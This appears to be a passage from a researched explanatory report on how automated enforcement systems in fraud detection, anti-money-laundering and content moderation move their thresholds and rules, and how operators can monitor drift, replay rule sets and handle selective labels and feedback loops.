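Here err(*t*) is 1 if the system held the payment by mistake and 0 if it let the payment through, *g* is the step size, and 0.05 is the fixed target. With *g* = 0.02, each correct decision raises the working rate by 0.001 and each mistake lowers it by 0.019. One mistake cancels out 19 correct decisions, so the system arrives at one mistake in 20.

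The table follows five legitimate payments. In this example, 5% of recent legitimate payments scored above 0.800, 3.2% above 0.840 and 1.4% above 0.894.

| Payment | *a*(*t*) | Threshold | Score | Held by mistake? | *a*(*t* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.31 | No | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.798 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.12 | No | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.838 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.014 |
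| 5 | 0.014 | 0.894 | 0.88 | No | 0.015 |

Payments 2 and 5 have the same score, but the system holds only payment 2. If the sixth payment were another mistake, the working rate would fall to −0.004. The system would then hold nothing, however high the score, until five more legitimate payments had gone through. A smaller step makes such swings rarer but slows the response to real change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version that adapts to the size of the change, so the operator doesn't need to know that size beforehand.

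The method is attractive because its guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out. Adding up the updates shows that, after *T* legitimate payments, the average error rate differs from the target by exactly (*a*(1) − *a*(*T* + 1)) ÷ (*g* × *T*). The working rate cannot fall below −*g*, because the system stops holding payments once the rate reaches zero. In the example, the average error rate can therefore exceed 5% by at most 3.5 ÷ *T*, which is 0.35 percentage points after 1,000 payments.

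But the guarantee covers only the average over time. The bank could hold far too many payments from one group of customers and too few from everyone else, and still meet the target. The update contains no term for missed fraud, so the system can hit its target exactly while catching very little fraud. The update also counts only the mistakes the bank learns about. If half of the customers whose payments the bank wrongly holds never reply, and the bank records those payments as fraud, the system will settle at a true error rate of nearly 10%.

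*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a system, Governor, whose thresholds move only after a statistical test. Governor monitors an AI agent and warns it when its behaviour matches a risky pattern, such as a long run of searching without acting. After every 50 tasks, Governor compares the success rate of tasks in which a rule fired with that of tasks in which it did not. It tightens the rule's threshold if the warnings seem to help and loosens it if they seem to hurt. The limit on consecutive search steps rose from 8 to 12, and the limit on the share of steps spent searching fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

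The comparison is weak evidence that the warnings work, because a rule fires only on tasks that run long enough to trigger it. Tasks with no warning averaged fewer than six steps and succeeded 87% of the time, against 96% for tasks with one. Deng explains that their failures came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. The limit of 0.70 also fell because the rule almost never fired, which is no evidence that firing more often would help. Withholding the warning at random from some eligible tasks would be a much fairer test.

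### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

People can change enforcement in the same way by moving a threshold themselves. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta's managers turned up the automatic filters, then turned them up again for the Palestinian territories alone because comments from there kept appearing. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Journal, reported that Meta had lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% for the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

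Meta confirmed part of this to its Oversight Board, the body it created to hear appeals against its decisions. According to the Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023), Meta lowered the thresholds for hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The Board says the change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, but it gives no percentages, so the 25% figure rests on the Journal's reporting. Meta acknowledged that the change made mistaken removals more likely. It called the change temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by December 11, two months later.

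Under the cost formula, if the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 80% would mean that Meta considered wrongly suppressing a comment four times as bad as missing a violation. At 40%, it would be two thirds as bad, and at 25%, one third as bad. The reported drop from 80% to 25% would therefore mean that Meta gave wrongly suppressing a Palestinian user's comment a twelfth of its earlier weight, relative to missing a violation. The changes required no rewording of the three policies, although Meta separately broadened its violence policy to cover posts that identified hostages.

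According to Ynetnews, Meta said it lowered the threshold because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That could justify a lower threshold, for the same reason that the bank above should lower its own when fraud doubles. Going from 40% to 25% would be right if the ratio of violating to permitted comments were twice as high as in the places where 40% was right. But this assumes the classifier works equally well in both places, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. If harmless comments in that dialect tend to get high scores, a lower threshold suppresses more of them.

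Outsiders could not check which explanation was right, because Meta did not publish error rates for its automated tools at the time (Human Rights Watch, *Meta's Broken Promises*, 2023). Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of suppressed content from October and November, all but one of them peaceful posts in support of Palestine. It had asked the public to send in examples, so the cases show that mistakes happened, but not how common they were or how many came from the lower thresholds. To find out, Meta would have had to rerun a random sample of comments at thresholds of 80%, 40% and 25%, and have people label the comments that got different verdicts.

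### Testing above and below the line

Banks have long done something similar when they monitor transactions for money laundering. Their software raises an alert when activity crosses a threshold, an investigator reviews it, and the bank reports the suspicious cases to the government. To check the threshold, analysts also review a sample of cases from each side of it. Vis (2022) explains the purpose of each sample in *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a master's thesis partly supervised at the Dutch bank Rabobank. The sample above the threshold (above-the-line testing) shows how many alerts waste investigators' time, which may be a reason to raise the threshold. The sample below it (below-the-line testing) shows how many suspicious cases the bank is missing, and whether that is more than it will accept.

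The result depends on how far below the threshold the analysts look. In the alert example, after fraud doubled, 150 payments a day scored between 0.80 and 0.85, just under the new threshold, and 40 of them were fraudulent. Analysts who reviewed 50 of these would find about 13 frauds and see the problem at once. If they instead drew 264 payments, the sample size in Vis's main experiments, at random from everything below the threshold, they would have a 69% chance of finding no fraud. But sampling only from just below the threshold would not reveal the other 100 missed frauds, which scored under 0.80.

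Testing many possible thresholds requires many reviews, so Vis compared five strategies for choosing which to test. Vis recommends bisection, which tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the right threshold, and repeats. With 20 possible thresholds, bisection needs at most five tests of 264 reviews each, or 1,320 reviews, compared with 5,280 for testing every threshold. In three simulated cases, bisection needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the correct threshold, but Vis recommends further tests, preferably on real transactions.

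Bisection works only if suspicious cases become steadily rarer as scores fall. Money launderers may break this pattern deliberately. Vis describes criminals who split large sums into transfers just below a publicly known limit. If they learn a bank's own threshold, suspicious cases may cluster just below that too. A threshold that moves on a predictable schedule could help them find it.

Testing is also of little use if the operator ignores the results. From 2004, US Bank used software that scored its customers' activity each month and raised a fixed number of alerts on the highest scores. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped alerts from six of its 22 detection rules, and from 2007 its staff tested just below those caps. In November 2011 they found that, over the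 previous year, between 30% and 80% of the cases they reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, gives an average of 50%.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing the problem. The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators, and in 2012 it had only about 30 for more than $340 billion in assets. An employee's notes described the number of alerts as "based solely on staffing levels". The bank's validation of the software gave no protection either, because the manager responsible for the software wrote the validation himself and a colleague approved it after reading the documentation.

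Under a later agreement with its regulator, the bank re-examined some of its past transactions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports on about $719 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million. The review also covered money transfers the bank had not monitored and customers whose risk it had misjudged, so the caps did not cause all of the late reports. About 9% of these alerts led to a report, compared with 30% to 80% in the earlier tests. The two groups of cases are not directly comparable, but one would expect a lower rate from a search that goes well beyond the cases just below the threshold.

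### New York's rule on transaction monitoring

New York requires some of these checks by law. Its Part 504 rule took effect in January 2017 and applies to state-chartered banks, branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. It would not have covered US Bank, which has a national charter.

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* requires these firms to test their monitoring programs end to end, before and after putting them into use. They must document their current detection rules and thresholds in plain terms, keep checking whether these are still relevant, and have procedures to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". Every year, the board or a senior officer must confirm that the program complies, and the firm must keep the supporting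 records for five years.

The first draft would have prohibited a firm from changing its program to make up for a lack of staff to review alerts. An alert quota is exactly this kind of change. The final rule dropped the ban. Instead, a firm that finds something in need of material improvement must document the problem and its plan to fix it, and make the record available to the regulator. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016), a law firm's summary, notes other concessions to the industry. For instance, the monitoring requirements apply only "to the extent they are applicable", and the program need only be "reasonably designed" to detect suspicious activity.

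Part 504 does not set a maximum rate of missed cases, a sample size or a schedule for testing below the line. A firm whose threshold changes daily could probably comply by documenting the formula and logging each value. Those records would be accurate, but a regulator couldn't tell from them whether the threshold had risen because crime had changed or because the queue was full. For that, the log would also need to include the reason for each change and the number of cases between the old and new thresholds. Similar questions arise for banks under US regulators' general guidance on models.

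### Scores that learn from analysts

An auditor who logs every threshold can still miss a change in enforcement, because the scores may change while the thresholds stay the same. FICO, best known for credit scores, also sells fraud detection software with an adaptive layer. When an analyst confirms or rejects a suspected fraud, the finding adjusts the weights of a model that modifies later scores. Scores can therefore change before the next full retraining, which can be many months away.

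In the textbook version of such an update, the system subtracts the predicted probability of fraud from the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), multiplies the difference by a small step size, and adds the result to the weight of each feature present in the payment. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the model gives a payment from a new phone a 30% chance of fraud. If the analyst confirms the fraud, the weight for new phones rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, which raises the model's odds of fraud for later payments from new phones by about 7%. If the analyst clears the payment, the weight falls by 0.03 and the odds by about 3%.

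This lets the system respond to a new kind of fraud within hours without changing the 0.80 threshold. A payment that would have scored 0.78 in the morning may score 0.81 in the afternoon and trigger an alert. An auditor therefore needs a copy of the weights from any moment being examined, or at least a frozen reference to score the same payments. An analyst's mistakes also spread quickly, because one wrong finding affects every later payment that shares a feature with the case. And since analysts mostly see payments with high scores, the system learns little about frauds that score low.

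### Pruning old fraud rules

Fraud systems usually combine a model with rules that people have written over the years. Each rule accepts a payment, declines it or sends it to an analyst, and when several apply, the system follows the one with the highest priority. Criminals change their methods, so a rule that once caught fraud may now stop only honest customers. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool from the fraud detection company Feedzai that finds rules to switch off.

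Rules have to be judged together because they affect one another. A rule with a poor record may be useful in the few cases that no stronger rule covers, and switching off a strong rule lets weaker ones decide. Some rules also add customers or cards to a blacklist that other rules check later. ARMS replays past payments through whole sets of rules, including the effects on blacklists, and searches for a set that does best on a goal the client chooses. One search method switches rules on one at a time, always adding the one that helps most. Another, genetic programming, starts from random sets, then repeatedly combines the best ones and makes random changes.

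Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS on six months of payments at two online merchants. They chose the rules on one month of data, tuned the search on the next and tested the result on the month after that. At the first merchant, ARMS removed about half of the 193 rules. At the second, it removed about 80% of the rules while keeping the false positive rate low.

For the first merchant, Aparício and colleagues describe performance as maintained, but their goal allowed ARMS to lose up to 5% of the original recall. If the original rules caught 150 frauds a day, a new set that caught 143 would still qualify. Some sets also met the limits in one month and broke them in the next. Sets chosen by the one-at-a-time method did this in one of four test periods at the first merchant and in two of four at the second. A release gate that used only the data on which ARMS had chosen the rules would have approved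 all of these sets. At the second merchant, choosing rules at random and keeping the best set worked about as well as genetic programming, which suggests that many of the rules were redundant.

A rule also looks useless when it is tested on a month in which the fraud it guards against did not occur. A rule written for a Christmas gift card scam would probably fail a test in June. The operator could mark such rules as protected, and ARMS already accommodates rules that a client must keep for business reasons. But someone still has to remember why each rule exists, which is harder when a system wrote the rules.

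At the first merchant, the system had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as there were confirmed frauds, and nobody had verified whether the declined payments were fraudulent. Aparício and colleagues excluded those payments when choosing rules, because learning from the system's own decisions would create a feedback loop. They also did not let ARMS change the rules that decline payments at this merchant, so the test provides no evidence about whether ARMS could safely prune the rules that affect customers most directly.

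### Fraud labels that arrive late

When a fraudulent payment gets through, the bank often learns of it only when the cardholder disputes the charge. Until then, the payment looks legitimate in the bank's records, so recent results look better than they are.

In the alert example, after fraud doubled, the bank caught 260 frauds a day and missed 140, so its recall fell from 75% to 65%. Suppose cardholders dispute half of the missed frauds within 30 days. A month later, the bank knows of only 70 misses for each day and calculates its recall as 260 ÷ 330, or 79%. If it compares this with the final figure of 75% from before the increase, recall seems to have improved.

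The bank can avoid this by measuring recall after the same number of days for each period. Thirty days after a typical day before the increase, it would have known of 25 misses and calculated a recall of 150 ÷ 175, or 86%. The drop from 86% to 79% shows that something is wrong, although both figures overstate recall. The comparison assumes that cardholders dispute charges as quickly as before, but they may not if criminals switch to small payments that people overlook.

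A threshold that adjusts itself every day has the same problem, because most of the recent frauds it missed are still labeled legitimate in its data. If the system waits for the disputes, its threshold will be a month or more behind the criminals' current methods. Below-the-line testing is faster, since analysts can review a sample of yesterday's payments today and call the cardholders if necessary.

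## Telling a change in the world from a change in the rules

Suppose a social network's filter removed 2.0% of posts in March and 3.4% in September. Users may have started posting worse things, the filter may have become stricter, or both. If the rules have not changed since March, the operator can dismiss the second explanation. But a self-revising system may have changed its rules many times since then, and most monitoring tools cannot distinguish the two explanations.

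### Kinds of drift

Statisticians describe drift using a few probabilities. In enforcement, *x* stands for the features of a case, such as the words in a post or the amount of a payment, and *y* for the correct verdict under the policy. P(*x*) describes the mix of cases that arrive, P(*y*) is the share that break the policy, and P(*y* given *x*) is the chance that a case with particular features breaks it.

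| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P(*x*), but not P(*y* given *x*) | Covariate shift or virtual drift | A network opens in Brazil and receives far more posts in Portuguese, which break the policy no more often than before |
| P(*y*), while violations and permitted cases each look the same as before | Label shift | Fraud doubles, but thieves use the same methods |
| P(*y* given *x*), because the world has changed | Real drift, or concept drift in the strict sense | A harmless word becomes slang for a drug |
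| P(*y* given *x*), because the policy has changed | No settled name | A network starts to forbid gambling advertisements |

These kinds overlap. Label shift also changes P(*y* given *x*), which is why payments with the same score became riskier when fraud doubled in the bank example. The names can also be hard to apply. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) class holiday spending as real drift and new fraud tactics as virtual drift, but one could easily argue the reverse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) say a monitor should instead separate harmful shifts, which raise the error rate by more than the operator will tolerate, from benign ones.

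The last row of the table is specific to enforcement. A post breaks a policy only because the operator says so, whereas a patient has a disease or doesn't regardless of the hospital's rules. If a network bans gambling advertisements, P(*y* given *x*) for those advertisements jumps from near 0 to near 1, although the advertisements are the same. The standard can also change without an announcement if reviewers start to interpret the old wording differently, as the change in Meta's reviewer training showed.

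After such a change, the labels in the operator's files still reflect the old standard. If gambling advertisements make up 0.5% of posts, a filter that follows the new policy perfectly will have a 0.5% error rate when an auditor checks it against the old labels. To compare error rates from before and after the change, the auditor needs people to relabel a sample of the earlier posts under the new policy.

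A revision of the rule set changes only the system's scores and verdicts, not the posts or the correct verdicts. Many monitors take the system's scores and verdicts as input, so a revision can look just like drift.

### Comparing the spread of scores

The most widely used monitor in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. When a bank builds a model, it divides the scores into bands and records the share of customers in each one. It later compares these expected shares, *e*, with the actual shares, *a*:

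PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*).

Here is the calculation for three bands.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* ÷ *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |

The products add up to about 0.047. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a change in one band cannot cancel a change in another.

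By custom, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 text by Lewis. By this standard, the population in the table is stable. Yet the share of cases in the high band has grown by half, so if the system acts on that band, it now acts on 50% more cases.

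The cut-offs have little justification. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without considering how often they give false alarms or miss changes. Both rates depend on the number of cases. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bands and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases. When they simulated a change that gave a true index of 0.1, the measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Potgieter and colleagues treat the 0.03% figure as a failure to detect the change, but a large sample should give a value near 0.1, which is below the cut-off. The underlying problem is that nobody has tied 0.25 to a particular amount of harm.

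A significance test does not solve this, because in a large sample even a very small shift is significant. If nothing has changed, the number of cases multiplied by the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. For three bands the 5% critical value is 5.99, so the shift in the table is significant in any sample of more than 128 cases. For a network with a million posts a day, a PSI of 0.000006 would be significant. It is better to decide beforehand how large a change would matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses a measure that takes the largest relative change in any band and compares it with a limit the user has chosen. In the table the largest relative change is 50%, in the high band.

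None of these measures shows why the scores have moved. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to everyone's record. The scorecard now rates everyone as riskier, although their actual risk hasn't changed. Similarly, if a network retrains its classifier and the new version gives higher scores to the same posts, the PSI rises even though users are behaving as before.

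### Watching the error rate

A second family of monitors checks whether the system is making more mistakes. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) both describe. It works as follows:

1. After each labelled case, DDM updates the error rate so far, *p*, and its standard error, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of labelled cases.
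2. It remembers the values of *p* and *s* from the point at which their sum was lowest, *p*(min) and *s*(min).
3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*(min) + 2*s*(min), DDM gives a warning. The system starts to train a replacement on the newest cases while the old version continues to decide.
4. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*(min) + 3*s*(min), DDM declares drift and the replacement takes over.

Suppose a system has made 50 mistakes in its first 1,000 labelled cases, and this is its best point so far. Then *p*(min) is 0.05 and *s*(min) is 0.0069, which puts the warning level at 0.064 and the drift level at 0.071. If the error rate on new cases doubles to 10%, DDM gives a warning after about 160 more cases and declares drift after about 390.

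When violations are rare, a large loss of recall barely changes the overall error rate. If the filter in the first example missed 2,000 violations instead of 1,000, its recall would fall from 90% to 80%, but its error rate would rise only from 0.7% to 0.8%. A variant called DDM-OCI, which *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) covers, therefore applies the same test to recall on the rarer class. Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors, but only on data with balanced classes, so their ranking may not hold for enforcement.

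DDM also assumes that the correct label arrives after each decision. A bank waiting for cardholders to dispute charges doesn't have those labels yet, and a social network never gets them for most posts.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Frequent checking also makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can produce one. If an operator tests a fresh sample every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar effect in a simulation using an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

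Their own test uses a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Before release, the operator measures the error rate on labelled cases, calculates an upper bound for the true rate and chooses a tolerance. After release, each new label updates a lower bound on the average error rate so far. The test raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. With an upper bound of 7% and a tolerance of two percentage points, for example, an alarm means that the average error rate since release is almost certainly above 9%. If the change is benign, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

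The test assumes that cases are independent and that the loss from a single mistake has an upper limit. The data can keep drifting in any way. The test needs true labels for a representative sample of cases, though the labels can arrive late. An audit sample is representative because the operator draws it at random, but appeals are not, since users rarely appeal when a filter wrongly leaves their post up.

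The average also makes the test slow to notice a late change. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 15%. Even if the operator knew each day's true error rate, the average would take another 134 days to pass 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The operator then loses the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm and gets only a minimum for the average time until one occurs.

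In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to use fewer human labels by having a model label many cases and people label a few. Their monitor uses the cases labelled by both to estimate the bias in the model's labels and correct for it. In one experiment they monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. A test with human labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530. Their monitor raised it at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest labelling model. This is an improvement, but even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps late, in a setup that allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

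Other methods use no labels from the period they monitor. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, sample many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and raise an alarm when these versions' predictions disagree unusually strongly with the deployed model's. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and they call the general problem an open challenge. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes a trade-off between methods based on errors, which need correct labels, and methods based on the data alone, which can flag harmless shifts.

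A change of policy is the hardest change to detect for monitors that don't use labels. When the network bans gambling advertisements, the posts, the scores and the disagreement between models all stay the same. A monitor that tracks only these will miss the change, even though the filter now misclassifies every gambling advertisement.

### Replaying both rule sets on both months

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to monitoring a self-revising system. It studies image classifiers that adjust their own weights during use, without labels. Such a model can collapse and assign every image to the same class, often without obvious signs. Schirmer and colleagues extend the sequential test to compare the average error of the successive versions with the error of the frozen original on the original data. When they deliberately made a model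 collapse, their monitor raised the alarm soon afterwards.

But such an alarm means only that errors have increased, which could be due to harder images or a bad update. In the collapse experiment, Schirmer and colleagues set a high tolerance so that harder images alone would not trigger the alarm. Changes in the traffic and changes in the rules can also mask each other. If a bad update takes effect in a month when the traffic is easy, the error rate may not change.

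The operator can tell a change in the world from a change in the rules by running both rule sets on both months' posts, which gives four removal rates. For the filter at the start of this section, two of those rates are already on record. The operator can get the other two by running each month's rules on the other month's posts.

| | March posts | September posts |
|---|---|---|
| March rules | 2.0% | 2.3% |
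| September rules | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The March rules remove 2.0% of the March posts and 2.3% of the September posts, so the change in traffic accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the rise. The September rules remove 2.9% of the March posts instead of 2.0%, so the revisions account for 0.9 points. Together, these account for 1.2 points of the 1.4-point rise. The remaining 0.2 points come from an interaction between the two changes. The new rules remove an extra 0.9% of posts in March and an extra 1.1% in September, because September has more of the posts that only the new rules catch.

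Some people prefer two numbers to three, but the two numbers depend on which change they make first. If they change the traffic first, the traffic accounts for 0.3 points and the rules for 1.1. If they change the rules first, the traffic accounts for 0.5 points and the rules for 0.9. Economists face the same choice when they use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, for instance to divide a pay gap between men and women into a part that reflects differences in experience and a part that reflects different pay for the same experience.

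The choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of the patients. They divided each gap into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and an unexplained part. With a linear model, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, but only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With the most complex model, there were reversals in 76 subsets, of which 19 were significant. Although most of the reversals were not significant, Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

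The same could happen to a filter. Suppose that between March and September threats become rarer and gambling advertisements more common, and that only the new rules cover gambling. The old rules might remove 2.0% of the March posts and 1.8% of the September posts, while the new rules remove 2.1% and 2.4%. The change in posts then lowers the removal rate by 0.2 percentage points under the old rules and raises it by 0.3 under the new ones. Publishing all four rates avoids having to choose one set of rules for the comparison.

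An operator has a big advantage over these researchers because it can run the rules and count the removals. The researchers have to use a statistical model to estimate how many men would have died if they had arrived in the same condition as the women.

The samples still have to be large enough. With 10,000 posts from each month, the standard error of the 0.2-point interaction in the first example would be about 0.14 points, so the interaction could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 posts from each month, the standard error would be about 0.04 points.

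The old cases also need to be ones that neither rule set was developed on. When Zha and colleagues removed the default approval from their parcel-claim rules, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on the cases the curator had used to develop the rules and by 2.9 points on cases drawn just before deployment. The difference cannot be attributed to new kinds of claims, because the curator had fitted the rules to the first set.

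The operator also can't tell from the four removal rates whether the extra removals were correct. To find out, people have to label a sample of the posts on which the two rule sets disagree. The operator can then replace the removal rates in the table with error rates. If the policy has also changed, people have to label each post under both the old and the new policy, which adds a third dimension to the table and brings the number of error rates to eight.

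Labels from both months also let auditors break down the traffic part further. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows how to divide a fixed model's loss of accuracy between a shift in P(*x*) and a shift in P(*y* given *x*). In its example, a model that predicts employment is trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. For a filter, a shift in P(*x*) would mean that more posts are now of kinds it always handled poorly, while a shift in P(*y* given *x*) would mean that the same posts now call for a different verdict. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also estimates each feature's contribution, with confidence intervals.

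### Where replay falls short

Replay requires the posts as they were before enforcement. If the network deleted everything it removed in March, the March rules would remove none of the stored March posts, and comparing them with September's would make the traffic seem to have become much worse. For replay to work, a filter that blocks posts at upload has to keep copies of them, which may conflict with privacy rules or limits on storing illegal material.

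Even a complete archive contains only what people posted under the rules of the time. A user suspended in March posted nothing in April, and others may have toned down their language after seeing posts disappear. Replaying looser rules on the April archive cannot show what these people would have written. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, makes a similar point about medicine. Doctors may treat patients differently as they come to trust or distrust an algorithm, which changes the data that later versions work with.

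Adversaries deliberately adapt to rule changes. Suppose a revision blocks a link-shortening service that spammers use. Replay on the March posts shows that it removes an extra 0.9% of posts. By September the spammers have switched to another service, and the revision removes only an extra 0.1%. The table would show a large negative interaction, and the switch would count as a change in traffic, although the revision caused it. The operator can avoid part of this problem by letting the new version judge live posts for a week or two while the old version still makes the decisions. Spammers then have nothing to react to, so the test measures the revision's immediate effect without their response. It will overstate the lasting effect if the spammers adapt later.

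The old rule set also has to keep working. If it relied on an outside company's language model, that model may no longer exist, as happened to two of the four models in Facchini's audit. If the network has since introduced a new kind of post, the old rules may be unable to process it.

Finally, monitors often change along with the system. EDDM, a variant of DDM, resets its record of the best performance whenever it signals drift, so it compares the next version only with that version's own results. Sangfor's SESG recomputes its threshold for unfamiliar traffic with every release. A PSI has the same weakness if the operator updates the expected shares every month. Suppose the share of posts with high scores grows from 10% to 15% over five months, one percentage point a month. With two bands, the index is about 0.001 each month, and the five values add up to less than 0.005. Compared with the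 original shares, the index is 0.023. The index grows roughly with the square of the change, so the values for several small changes add up to much less than the value for the whole change.

Recalibration can still be necessary. Schirmer and colleagues use a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors, and they recompute the threshold for high uncertainty after every update because updates change the scale of the uncertainty. But they always use the same 1,000 labelled cases and compare the result with the frozen original. They also acknowledge that only labels from the monitored period can show whether uncertainty is still a good stand-in for error. An operator who has to recalibrate a monitor can treat the recalibration like any other revision and run the old and new settings on the same month's traffic before switching.

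## When the system shapes the evidence used to judge it

An operator needs correct labels to measure an error rate or to check whether a revision's extra removals were right. But an enforcement system affects which cases get a label, and sometimes what the label is. If the operator uses those labels to judge or retrain the system, it is partly comparing the system with itself.

### Labels that exist for only some cases

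A bank that declines a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is called the selective labels problem, where the operator knows the true outcome only for cases the system treated in a certain way. A social network has a milder version. Reviewers can still judge a removed post, because whether it breaks the policy doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. But in practice, they usually look at a removed post again only if its author appeals.

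Suppose the filter from the first section, which removes 9,000 violations and 6,000 permitted posts a day, learns from appeals. Of those permitted posts, 2,000 come from businesses, which appeal half of the removals, and 4,000 from private users, who appeal 5%. All of these appeals succeed, and the operator labels every other removed post a violation. After retraining, the filter leaves more business posts up. But nearly all the private posts it removed are labeled as violations in its training data, so it removes more posts like them.

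| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Permitted business posts removed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Permitted private posts removed | 4,000 | 7,500 |
| Successful appeals | 1,200 | 625 |
| Precision, judging by appeals | 92% | 96% |
| True precision | 60% | 53% |

Mistakes have risen by a third and shifted to the people least likely to complain, although the operator's figures show a drop of almost half.

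Selective labels can also affect a system's first version. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a model that the city of Rotterdam introduced in 2017 to score every welfare recipient's risk of fraud. The model learned from people the city had already investigated. If the city had rarely investigated some kinds of recipient, the model had little evidence about them.

Lenders have long tried to fill such gaps with reject inference, estimating how declined applicants would have behaved. The simplest method assumes that they would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have similar scores, and loan officers accept 700 and decline 300 for reasons they don't record. If 35 of the 700 (5%) default, the lender assumes that 15 of the 300 would have defaulted. But if the officers noticed real warning signs, the true number might be 60. The lender's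 data fit both possibilities equally well. To find out, it would have to accept some of these applicants at random and bear the losses.

### Feedback loops

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues gave an early formal account of how selective labels can reinforce themselves. They modelled police patrols with an urn that contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

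Suppose a patrol has a 6% chance of discovering a crime in the red neighbourhood and a 5% chance in the black one. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, 55% would go to the red neighbourhood. But if a share *p* of the balls is red, the urn gains on average 0.06 × *p* red balls and 0.05 × (1 − *p*) black ones a day. The red share of new balls is therefore always higher than the red share in the urn, and in the long run almost every patrol goes to the red neighbourhood. A fraud team that chooses whom to investigate in proportion to its past discoveries would have the same problem.

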